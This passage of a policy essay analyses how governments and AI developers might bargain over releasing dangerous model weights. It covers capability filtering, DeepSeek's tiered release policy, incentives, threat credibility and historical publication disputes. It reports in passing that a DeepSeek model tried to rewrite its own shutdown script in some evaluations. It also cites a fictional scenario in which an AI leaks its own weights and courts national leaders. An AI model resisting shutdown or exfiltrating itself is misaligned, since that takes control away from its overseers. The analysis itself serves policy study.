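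Staged releases also tend to fall behind schedule. The parties can agree in advance on what happens if an agency misses the date for the next step, since otherwise the developer has to keep waiting or defy the government. For hosted access, the next group of users could get the model unless officials produce evidence against expanding access, because the developer can still cut those users off later. That default would be reckless for the final step of an open-weight release, where requiring an explicit decision to publish would be safer.

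### Removing dangerous knowledge before publication: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model in October 2026, promised to release the weights by 4 November, and explained how it had reduced the model's hacking skill. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had not set out to teach the model to hack. The skill grew with further training, and the company traced it to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the training exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

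Moonshot then compared the filtered model with a version trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. For each task, the model got the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the target run code the model chose, with the usual protections switched on. The unfiltered version succeeded in 90.5% of the tasks, the filtered one in 81% and the older Kimi K3 in 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

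So filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker could probably recover the difference by trying a few more times. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, with a chance $p$ of success, the share solved in three attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^3$$

Moonshot's results would then imply a $p$ of about 54% for the unfiltered version and 43% for the filtered one. With five attempts instead of three, which would add little cost, the filtered version would solve about 94% of the tasks. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because real tasks differ in difficulty and extra attempts help less with the hardest ones.

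The effect is probably modest because hacking overlaps so heavily with programming. A model has to find bugs to fix them, and finding a bug is much of the work of exploiting it. Filtering may work better in biology, where a model could serve most customers well without detailed information on how to make a virus more dangerous. A government worried mainly about pathogens therefore has more to gain from asking for filtering than one worried about cyberattacks.

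Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It judged this by comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months, and did not claim to have made the model harmless. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open model from another Chinese developer, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test, so by that measure K3.1 Pro also did not add to the cyber capability people could already download.

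But a developer can keep Moonshot's promise and still publish a model with a skill that another developer considers too dangerous for general use. AISI later found K3.1 Pro about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, which Anthropic has never put on general release.

K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so Moonshot could filter the data during training it was already doing. A developer with a finished model would have to repeat some of its training. In a negotiation, the developer could offer to host the full version behind safeguards while it trains a filtered one for publication. The government would gain some time and somewhat less dangerous weights. Both are worth having, but the filtered model's remaining capabilities would still need testing.

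Two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, have announced similar measures to reduce the hacking skill of their advanced models, 观察者网 reports. They may also be anticipating regulation. About a week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws. The draft rules were still open for comment in late October. If Beijing applied such rules to published weights, this filtering could become a legal condition of release.

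### Publishing only after tests: DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on when it would release the weights of future models. The next day 观察者网 noticed that the document was no longer on the company's website. DeepSeek may have been revising or reconsidering it, so the policy is better evidence of what a Chinese developer is willing to consider than of what DeepSeek will do.

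DeepSeek had decided to approve hosted access and open weights separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A recent evaluation by Concordia AI illustrates why. In some tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down 40% of the time without the company's filters and 12% with them. Approval based on the lower figure would mislead someone running the downloaded weights without the filters. DeepSeek therefore planned to turn the filters off when testing any model it was considering for publication.

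The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek places a model in one of three tiers in each area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. A model with mediocre overall scores can therefore be placed in the strictest tier for biology.

| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
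|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest model that people can already download | Ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to that model or better, but below the leading closed models | Risk analysis, measures to reduce the danger, tests without filters, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to the leading closed models or better | A documented safety margin below DeepSeek's red lines, and approval by the ethics committee |

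DeepSeek's red lines are levels of danger it will not accept, taken from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For L2 models, the company must also prefer safety measures that still work after release and consider publishing in stages, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

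These tiers give negotiators an agreed comparison, which they lacked in the dispute over Fable 5. They also settle easy cases quickly. If a model adds nothing in any of the four areas to what people can already download, a government gains very little by delaying it. On Moonshot's own hacking test, K3.1 Pro would have been an L1 model, because V4.1-Flash had scored higher.

But the reference points move. When a developer publishes an L2 model, it becomes the new standard, so a slightly weaker model that would have been L2 the day before drops to L1 and needs only an ordinary evaluation. The leading closed models also improve every few months, so an unreleased L3 model can become L2 without getting any safer. DeepSeek partly guards against this by recording a release's cumulative contribution to the danger as well as its marginal one. The red lines matter more because they are supposed to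 be fixed. Unless DeepSeek defines them strictly, the policy would mostly delay releases by several months, which is roughly how far open models already trail closed ones.

Outsiders would find it hard to check how strictly DeepSeek applies the red lines. The company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, product and operations as well as safety, law and policy. DeepSeek does require the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. It would also state in each model's documentation which risks it had assessed and why it decided to publish.

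The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has proposed a tiered system in which a model's assessed risk would also determine how openly the developer releases it. The proposal, by Özcan and colleagues, would leave less to the developer because they want outside institutions and experts to assess systems and define the thresholds. They expect public bodies to regulate how people use the models and to invest in society's ability to withstand misuse.

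DeepSeek's version is more precise about what happens to a particular model, and the company could apply it next week, but the think tank's version gives people more reason to believe the result. In a negotiation over a DeepSeek model, a foreign government could usefully ask to see the margin analysis in confidence and to repeat the tests without filters. Both requests would fit DeepSeek's own procedure, so the company should find them easier to accept than an outside standard.

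### What the parties can trade for restraint

The developer gives something up in each of these settlements, and so does a rival government that restrains its own developers. In return, the other side can offer them access, exclusivity, testing, money or chips, some of which are much easier to take back than others.

Access suits allied governments best. The June expansion of Project Glasswing covered organisations in more than 15 countries, which gave their governments a reason to want the arrangement to continue. In return, an ally might lend its testers or hold its own developers to the same terms. Hosted access costs little to provide. The developer can also withdraw it, which the June order made look like a threat. The offer would be worth more with a promise of notice before any withdrawal, or of uninterrupted access for a few named hospitals and power companies.

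China already uses access this way, with open weights. At a conference in Shanghai in July, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization. Cheung and Wang describe access to models as its main benefit for developing countries. If Washington asks Beijing to stop publishing frontier weights, it is asking China to weaken its offer to those countries. A serious proposal would have to give those countries another way to use the models, perhaps hosted access with guarantees against being cut off.

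Trusted partners like exclusivity because it gives them a few months' use of a tool that others cannot buy. The developer can charge for this access and recover part of its lost revenue. But exclusivity also gives partners a commercial advantage over competitors who are not on the list, and a reason to lobby for keeping the list short. A fixed end date limits both problems. The developer's main worry is usually that a rival will launch first while it waits, and a government can reduce that risk by treating equivalent models alike. The source who explained the GPT-5.6 request to Axios said this was now happening with all models "of that caliber".

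A government can help with testing at little expense, and developers often need the help. Government testers know things about weapons and secret hacking techniques that a company cannot legally find out. A government could also guarantee a date for its verdict, which may be worth more to a company planning a launch than the tests themselves. In June, most of the help went from developer to government, when Anthropic promised staff and computing power for joint research.

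Money can compensate for a delay or fund defensive work. Anthropic's $100 million of free use would come to about $500,000 for each of 200 partners, and it gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers often have to repair the flaws that others find. Governments could fund such work without rewarding anyone for holding a dangerous model. Paying a developer not to publish is riskier, because it may encourage other developers to threaten to publish.

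#### The case against "chips for safety"

Advanced chips are the most valuable thing the United States could offer China. In a trade of "chips for safety", Washington would relax its export controls and Beijing would keep the most dangerous weights private. There is a reasonable case for this trade, because a shortage of chips was probably one of Moonshot's reasons for publishing Kimi K3, and with more chips a Chinese developer could earn more from hosted access instead. Beijing would also value the chips highly, since DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

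A promise to withhold one model loses its value when someone else releases an equivalent, probably within months, but the chips sold in exchange would work for years. The buyer could use them to train the next dangerous model. If Beijing broke its promise after delivery, Washington could stop further sales but could not get the chips back.

The trade would also be hard to check, because inspectors can count chips in a shipment but cannot easily tell whether a developer has privately passed its weights to the military or to another company. It would weaken one of the few controls that still limit how widely a hostile state can run a published model. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in keeping them short of chips, argues that China already makes up for part of its chip shortage by distilling American models. If Anthropic is right, extra chips would add to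 an advantage that the controls were meant to prevent.

Rented computing would be a better offer than exported chips. Chinese developers could serve customers from data centres in a third country, and the operators could cut off any developer that published a model it had agreed to withhold. The contract would have to exclude training, because a developer could otherwise take the trained weights back to China. The offer would also need support in Congress, where the House has voted to restrict such remote access.

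## Bargaining with a single developer that threatens to publish

This section considers a developer that alone has a dangerous capability, can publish the weights in minutes, and says it will unless a government meets its terms. The case is hypothetical, since no developer appears to have made such a threat publicly as of December 2026. Moonshot had not asked any government for something in return for waiting when it published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026. The closest fictional case is probably AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which an AI system leaks its own weights to Hugging Face, GitHub and file-sharing networks and then courts the leaders of several dozen countries. But because the weights are already public when that system starts bargaining, it can't threaten to publish them.

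A developer needs to prepare in advance to publish a model's weights within minutes. Uploading Kimi K3's weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three and a half hours, but a developer that has already put the files on a private page of a sharing site only has to change a setting. The company running the site can also freeze that page, so officials should find out on the first day where the copies are.

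### What the developer wants

The simplest motive is profit. Open weights attract customers and let other companies pay for hosting, and each month of delay gives rivals time to catch up. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguishes a threat to do something one would rather not do from a statement that only tells the other side about one's own incentives. A developer that expects to profit from publishing is hardly making a threat in this sense. A government can respond by replacing some of the lost income, for instance by buying hosted access for its agencies and hospitals.

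Other developers believe that powerful models ought to be open. According to SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side*, one argument in July's industry letter is that start-ups, universities and hospitals cannot afford to train frontier models or pay frontier prices for every task. Developers who hold this view may see an offer of money as a bribe. Cheap hosted access for those users or a fixed publication date would address more of these developers' concern. They may also change their minds if tests show that the model is more dangerous than they thought.

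A developer looking for political leverage wants something unrelated to the model, such as the end of an investigation or relief from sanctions. Schelling discusses a similar problem in trade talks, where a country negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars can threaten to raise some other tariff purely as a punishment, but has to postpone the threat if the negotiators may discuss only cheese and cars. A government could likewise send negotiators who can settle access and safeguards but have no authority over sanctions.

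A developer that threatens to publish a model to extort money does not want to publish it, because publication would destroy the model's value and probably put its managers in court. It makes the threat only because the public would lose more than the sum it demands. If the government pays, the developer has a reason to make the same threat with its next model.

A government cannot safely test which of these developers it faces, because the test is to ignore the threat and see whether the developer publishes. A developer that wanted profit or openness would publish anyway, while an extortionist would gain nothing by publishing. The developer's stated motives are not a reliable guide either, because an extortionist has every reason to claim to believe in openness.

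### What makes the threat believable

Any developer with the weights can publish them, so the ability to publish is weak evidence that a developer would carry out its threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling quotes a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who carries explosives to keep the police away. The character explains that he is protected by people's belief that he would use the explosives, not by having them.

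A threat is harder to believe when carrying it out would hurt the person making it. Schelling's example is a man who knocks on a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. By the same logic, a developer known for its devotion to open models is more convincing than a listed company with a product to protect. But officials should not assume a developer is bluffing just because it would lose more than the public would. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, argues that a credible threat does not have to hurt the opponent more than the person carrying it out.

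People who would rather not carry out a threat can make it believable by giving up the choice of whether to carry it out. Schelling borrows the legal term "last clear chance" for the final moment when someone can still prevent an accident. A threat is strongest when the other side visibly has that chance and the person making the threat no longer does.

A developer might try to commit itself to its threat with a timer that publishes the weights on Friday. If nobody can stop the timer, the government gains nothing by giving in, so the developer has to commit to publishing if the government refuses and holding back if it agrees. If the developer keeps the off-switch, it may still back down. It could give the switch to an outsider with instructions to use it only after a deal, but the government could then bargain with the outsider. Schelling sees the same weakness in a buyer who bets a third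 party that he will not raise his offer. Spreading the switch among people in several countries would make it harder for the government to reach them all, but would also make an accidental release more likely.

The threat to publish is also unusual because a developer can carry it out only once for each model. Schelling recommends breaking a large threat into small ones, so that carrying out the first few makes the rest believable. Publishing a tenth of a model would have no effect, but a developer could publish a weaker model as a demonstration. A government should treat that as much stronger evidence that the threat is credible than a press release.

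If the government refuses and the deadline arrives, the threat has failed. Publishing would no longer win the developer anything from the government, except perhaps a reputation that helps it next time. Schelling points out that both sides then have an interest in undoing the commitment, though they may disagree about how. Officials can help by giving the developer an excuse to back down, such as a new test result or an outside review that it can say changed the situation. *Arms and Influence*, Schelling's later book, notes that nations have bluffed but have also meant their threats and changed their minds at the last moment.

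### Why the two sides may fail to settle

If publication would harm the public more than it would benefit the developer, some payment should suit both sides. Similarly, war harms both sides, and they could in theory avoid it by agreeing on the likely outcome in advance. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders fail to do so. They have reason to hide or misrepresent what they know, and they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement.

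His example of hidden knowledge is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than the Russians realised. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply told them this, and proving it would have meant explaining how Japan planned to win.

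A developer would have much the same difficulty. The most convincing proof that its model is dangerous is a list of the flaws it has found, but a government with that list can start repairing them. The government also has reason to hide how badly exposed its systems are, because the developer could use that information to demand more. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to conflict between humans and AI systems, and expects bargaining to fail partly because AI capabilities are so hard to measure, a problem that applies equally to bargaining between a company and a government.

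The government also has to guess how much the developer wants. Powell (2006) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a larger offer is more likely to be accepted but requires the government to give up more if it is. An offer large enough to satisfy the developer however much it wants would, in most cases, be much larger than necessary.

Trust is the deeper problem. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate by punishing cheats in the next round, but a gunslinger who has been killed cannot punish anyone. If a developer breaks a deal by publishing its model, the government is in a less extreme position. It can still prosecute the developer and refuse later deals, but it can do nothing about the published model.

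The lack of trust is a bigger problem when the developer's bargaining position weakens over time. In Fearon's account, a declining state may start a war because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The developer is the declining side here, since its threat gives it no leverage once someone else makes an equivalent model available. If it suspects that officials are stalling, it has a reason to publish now. A promise to be generous in five months will not reassure it, because the government will have little reason to keep the promise by then.

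Some concessions also put the other side in a stronger position to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and a destructive war followed. Giving a developer advanced chips would strengthen its position in this way. Money can buy chips too, but a government could pay in forms that strengthen the developer less, such as tax relief or a long contract for ordinary services.

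### What a deadline does

Talks like these would probably go to the last minute. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) reports laboratory experiments in which a large share of the agreements came in the final seconds before time ran out. Each side hopes the other will move first, because an early concession looks like desperation and, until the very end, each side loses little by waiting.

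Settling at the last minute is dangerous when the government needs several signatures to complete a deal and the developer can publish the model with one click. In a wage dispute, by contrast, a deal reached an hour late means only an hour of lost work. The parties can reduce the risk by agreeing at the start that any deal in principle triggers a standstill of, say, 72 hours to complete the paperwork.

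A developer that threatens to publish may not get better terms by shortening its deadline. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (Karagözoğlu and Kocher, 2019) reports an experiment in which opening offers, concessions and final terms were very similar under different amounts of time pressure. More pressure did lead to more breakdowns and more last-moment deals. If these results carry over, a developer that cuts its deadline from two weeks to two days mainly raises the chance that both sides lose.

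People who issue ultimatums seem to regularly set deadlines that are too short, as they tended to do in the experiment in *Ultimatum Deadlines*. The paper's theory suggests allowing more time when one is unsure of the other side's situation, unless the uncertainty is very large. A developer, for example, will rarely know how long a finance ministry takes to approve a payment.

Officials can tell the developer their deadline. Negotiators often hide their final deadlines, but those in *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* did better when they revealed them, whether their alternatives to a deal were good or bad. A government that needs nine days to authorise money should therefore say so on the first day. It has more reason to keep its repair schedule private, because a developer that knows the repairs will be finished in three weeks also knows when its threat will lose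 most of its force.

### An illustrative example: paying for each quiet month

Suppose a developer has a six-month lead, and publishing its model now is worth $1 billion to it, a value that falls evenly to zero over those six months. Once published, the model harms the public by $200 million a month until somebody else releases an equivalent. If the developer publishes today, it gains $1 billion and the public loses $1.2 billion, so paying it a total between those two amounts to withhold the model for the six months would leave both sides better off.

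A single payment fails anyway, because the developer can take $1.1 billion from the government today and publish tomorrow. The developer would then have made about $2.1 billion in total, and the public would have lost $2.3 billion. The developer could promise to delete the weights, but it could not prove that it had deleted every copy.

Schelling's remedy is to divide the bargain into small steps, so that neither side ever risks much on the other's good faith. Let $V$ be the value of publishing today, $L$ the lead in months, $h$ the monthly harm and $r$ a payment made after each month without publication. Waiting a month costs the developer $V/L$, and it saves the public $h$. A monthly payment therefore works if

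$$\frac{V}{L} \le r \le h$$

With a six-month lead, $V/L$ is about $167 million a month, so both sides gain at any rate between that and $200 million. At $180 million a month, the developer receives $1.08 billion from the public, $80 million more than it would get by publishing. The payment avoids $1.2 billion of harm, so the public is $120 million better off.

| Lead | Monthly payment the developer needs | Most the public should pay | Result |
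|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $250 million | $200 million | No price works |
| 5 months | $200 million | $200 million | Exactly one price works |
| 6 months | $167 million | $200 million | A deal is possible |
| 7 months | $143 million | $200 million | A deal is possible |

A shorter lead makes a deal harder because the developer loses the same $1 billion over fewer months, so each month of silence costs it more. Most estimates from 2026 put the lead at four to seven months. On these figures, a four-month lead leaves no room for a deal, while seven months allows a comfortable one.

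The monthly scheme can still fail at the end. After the sixth quiet month, the government has no selfish reason to make the last payment. A developer that foresees this may publish at the start of that month, and a government that expects this publication may not pay for the fifth. The parties can keep the whole deal from unravelling by placing the money with a bank or neutral third party that releases it on schedule.

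They also have to define a quiet month, because a developer could leak the weights anonymously and blame a thief. When a promise is hard to check, Schelling advises tying payment to something everyone can observe, even if it is not quite what the parties care about. The contract could end payments if the weights appear anywhere, whoever put them there. This would be harsh on a developer that really had been robbed, but it would give the developer a strong reason to guard the files. Such a clause would not reveal a secret sale to a single buyer.

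The figures are very different for a more dangerous model. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that publishing a model able to help substantially with biological weapons, before adequate defences exist, would cause expected damage of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Even the lower figure is about $8.3 billion a month, so some price would be acceptable to both sides even with a lead of less than a week. But possible prices would range from $167 million to $8.3 billion a month, and the developer would have a strong incentive to demand one near the top.

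### When several developers could publish

Paying one developer is a good bargain only if the others stay quiet too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any member of a group can act alone and affect everyone. If each of $N$ developers independently has a chance $p$ of publishing, the chance that at least one does is

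$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

With five developers and a 10% chance each, this comes to 41%. With ten developers it is 65%.

A harmful publication can happen even if no developer in the group is greedy or reckless. In the paper's model, every developer wants what is best for the public and estimates the value of publishing with some random error. Most correctly hold back, but the most optimistic one decides for all. If the harm from publishing is as large as the typical error, one developer acting alone would publish by mistake about 16% of the time, and at least one of four developers would do so about 50% of the time. The paper gives the real example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm.

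This limits what a payment can achieve. If a government pays one of the five developers and that developer's chance of publishing falls to zero, the overall risk drops only from 41% to 34%. The calculation assumes that the developers decide independently. But they read many of the same test results and watch each other's releases, so their mistakes probably overlap, and the true risk lies between 10% and 41%.

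Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to correct for the bias. Developers can pool their evidence before deciding. If they cannot talk, each can ask whether it would still want to publish if it knew that all the others had decided not to. They can also vote and accept the result. National law is of limited help, because the country that views publication most favourably will allow it.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If five agencies must each approve a release and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block a harmless model 41% of the time. At least five parts of the US government joined the technical talks over Fable 5, so this is a realistic worry.

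*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes this idea and defends people who act without general consent. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss a possible counterexample, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. A vote among everyone with access to those documents would almost certainly have gone against releasing them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A simpler reply for model weights is that a developer can correct a mistaken delay but not a mistaken publication.

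### Pay, prohibit, seize, repair or refuse

A government facing the threat has five main responses, and most of them become harder if the developer is abroad.

| Response | Developer at home | Developer abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Pay it to wait | Courts can enforce the contract | Sanctions or politics may rule out payment, and the two sides may share no court |
| Prohibit publication | Officials can threaten its managers with prosecution | Only its own government can give the order |
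| Seize the weights | Police and cloud companies can act together | Needs the home government's help, or amounts to a cyberattack |
| Repair defences first | Can start at once | Can start at once, probably without the developer's help |
| Call the bluff | Officials can judge its finances and motives fairly well | The home government may quietly support the threat |

The usual objection to paying is that other developers will copy the threat, and it is very strong in the example. The deal at $180 million a month leaves the public $120 million better off after the $1.08 billion payment. The government loses on average if paying has more than about an 11% chance of leading one other developer, which would otherwise have stayed quiet, to demand and get the same money.

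A government can weaken the objection by buying hosted access for defenders instead of paying a developer not to publish. It could make the same offer to any developer with a comparable model, at a price close to what commercial customers pay. This would give a developer seeking profit much of what it wanted, without paying extra to one that makes threats. The offer would still reward companies for building dangerous models, as the ordinary market already does.

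A ban works mainly by making publication less attractive to the developer. If publishing is worth $1 billion but would put the managers in prison, they may settle for much less. In the United States, the quickest way to impose a ban would be an export letter. But a developer that hears a letter is coming can publish before it arrives, and Fearon shows that a large advantage from striking first shrinks the range of agreements that either side will keep. Officials would therefore have to freeze the accounts that hold the files at the moment they deliver the letter.

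Seizing every copy of the weights would remove the developer's ability to publish them. But weights the size of Kimi K3's fit on one portable drive, and a developer planning a threat has good reason to keep several copies. If there are five copies and the police have a 90% chance of finding each, they will find all five about 59% of the time. A failed raid would probably lead the developer to publish. Seizure is therefore reasonable only when the government knows where the copies are and believes the developer will publish anyway.

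Repairing defences is the best place to start because it works against every motive and in every country. Repairs also weaken the developer's bargaining position. If the $200 million of monthly harm falls in proportion to the share of systems still vulnerable, and defenders repair a quarter of those systems each month, the harm drops below $167 million a month in less than three weeks. The government then no longer has a reason to pay the developer's price, so it might need only a short standstill or a single payment. Repairs help much less against a biological threat, where defences could take years.

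Calling the bluff means refusing to pay and accepting the risk that the developer will publish. Paying $1.08 billion to avoid $1.2 billion of harm makes sense only if the government is at least 90% sure that the developer would otherwise publish, so in most cases of suspected extortion it should refuse. But if publication would cause $8.3 billion of harm a month, the same payment makes sense even if the chance of publication is just over 2%. Extortionists would therefore be drawn to the models for which refusing is most dangerous.

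Schelling advises committing to refuse before anyone makes a threat. A developer that expects a refusal may never commit itself to publishing unless paid, but once it has, refusing only guarantees the damage. He compares this with the secret ballot, which protects voters from intimidation because they cannot prove how they voted. A law that forbids officials to pay for non-publication could protect a government in a similar way. It would need an exception for buying access, or it would also rule out sensible deals with developers that only want to be paid for waiting.

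A threat from abroad would usually affect several countries, which would have to agree on who pays. If the $200 million of monthly harm in the example is spread evenly over five countries, each saves $40 million by preventing publication, so the developer's minimum of $167 million isn't worth paying alone. Even four countries together would save only $160 million. All five therefore have to contribute, and any one of them can block the deal by holding out for a smaller share.

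## How earlier disputes over dangerous publications were settled

The threat to publish a model is still hypothetical, but governments have several times tried to keep others from publishing dangerous knowledge. Their targets have included a magazine article, two scientific papers and a set of mathematical findings. Officials usually had little time and uncertain authority, and they could not take the knowledge back once it was published.

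### The hydrogen bomb article, 1979

In early 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. It explained how the hydrogen bomb works, which the US government had kept secret since the early 1950s. Morland had pieced the design together from encyclopaedias, published articles, interviews and tours of weapons plants, without ever seeing a classified document. He and his editors wanted to show that nuclear secrecy mainly prevented public debate.

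The editors asked the government only to check the article's accuracy, and planned to print it that spring. The Department of Energy replied that parts of it were secret under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers information about the design of nuclear weapons even when a private citizen works it out alone. Officials offered to rewrite those parts, but the editors refused and said they would publish unless a court stopped them. The government had only days to act. It sued on 8 March and got a temporary order blocking publication the next day.

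Judge Robert Warren first suggested a panel of mediators, which the government accepted and the magazine declined. On 26 March he barred publication until the case could be decided. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a bomb faster, though he did not think it would let anyone build one at home. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage free speech, while wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war.

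The order bound only the magazine. By suing, the government had also confirmed that Morland was broadly right, which he could not have proved himself. Other people started looking, and a researcher working for the magazine's side found weapons reports that the government had declassified by mistake on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, wrote his own account of the bomb in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley, but the *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue.

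The government delayed the article's publication by a little over six months, which is within the range of most estimates of a frontier model's lead. Warren's comparison of mistakes applies well to an open-weight release, which also cannot be undone. The dispute over what the article added to public sources resembles the argument over whether a jailbroken Fable 5 gave attackers anything new.

In other ways the article was easier to contain. A government that read it would still have needed nuclear material, factories and years of engineering, whereas anyone with enough chips can run a downloaded model the same day. But a developer can control its weights more easily than Morland could control his idea. No hobbyist can reconstruct a frontier model from library research, so a rival has to pay to train its own.

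### The H5N1 influenza papers, 2011–2012

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

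Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*, and both expected to publish in the usual way. Nobody was making a threat here either. Both scientists argued that the results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. With no fixed deadline, the time available depended mostly on how long the journals would wait.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not order this, and the government passed the board's advice to the journals as a request. The journals were willing to consider the request if the government found a way to give the missing details to researchers who needed them.

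This was much like giving trusted partners access to a model, except that the partners received a paper. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, also announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. They later extended the pause to about a year.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including both lead researchers, representatives of the journals and funders, and participants from Indonesia and Vietnam, where the original viruses had come from. Those countries had some leverage. Indonesia had stopped sharing flu samples a few years earlier because it saw little benefit in it, and in 2011 the WHO's members had agreed on a framework that tied sharing viruses to receiving some of the benefits. Withholding the results from countries that had supplied the samples could have endangered that agreement.

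The group preferred publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody could quickly work out who would hold the omitted details, who would qualify to see them and how to stop those people passing them on. The group wanted to use the delay to explain the research to the public and review laboratory safety.

At the end of March the American board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had clarified, among other things, that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. Michael Osterholm, who was on the board, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result.

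Fouchier's own government, in the Netherlands, still insisted that he needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to *Science* in the United States, because European rules covered technology that could help someone make biological weapons. He argued that the rules exempted basic research, but he applied under protest and received the licence in late April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside two years later without deciding whether basic research was exempt.

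Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May, about four and a half months after the board's first recommendation, and Fouchier's on 22 June, about six months after it. In the meantime, the US government adopted a policy for reviewing such research while it was still being planned or carried out.

This is the older dispute that most resembles international talks over a dangerous model. An American panel asked for changes to a Dutch paper, the Dutch government had licensing power over only one of the two papers, and a UN agency could bring everyone together but not impose a decision. If the Netherlands had refused the licence, Kawaoka's paper would still have come out. A government would be in much the same position if it blocked its own developer's model while a foreign developer released one.

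But the H5N1 talks had advantages that talks over AI would lack. The WHO already ran a flu network that most countries relied on, and the main governments involved were allies. The researchers cared about their reputations but weren't losing revenue each week. Negotiators also had months, while governments had eleven days for Kimi K3.

The problem that prevented partial publication of the H5N1 research would be easier to solve for an AI model. A developer can end a researcher's hosted access at any time, whereas nobody could make a researcher forget the withheld details after reading them. The H5N1 dispute therefore does not prove that limited access to a model would fail.

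### Disclosure deadlines in software security

People who find flaws in software often want the company responsible to act faster than it would like. Many tell the company privately and set a date on which they will publish the details, whether or not it has fixed the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that handles such reports, has traditionally allowed 45.

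The threat is easy to believe because the finder loses little by publishing and treats every company alike. It also seems to work. Project Zero reported in 2020 that companies were fixing almost 98% of its findings within the deadline, whereas some fixes took more than six months when the team began.

A strict deadline can still expose users for very little gain. In January 2015 Google's Project Zero team published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Project Zero soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies that were close to releasing a fix. Since 2021 it has normally waited 30 days after a fix before publishing technical details, so that users have time to install it.

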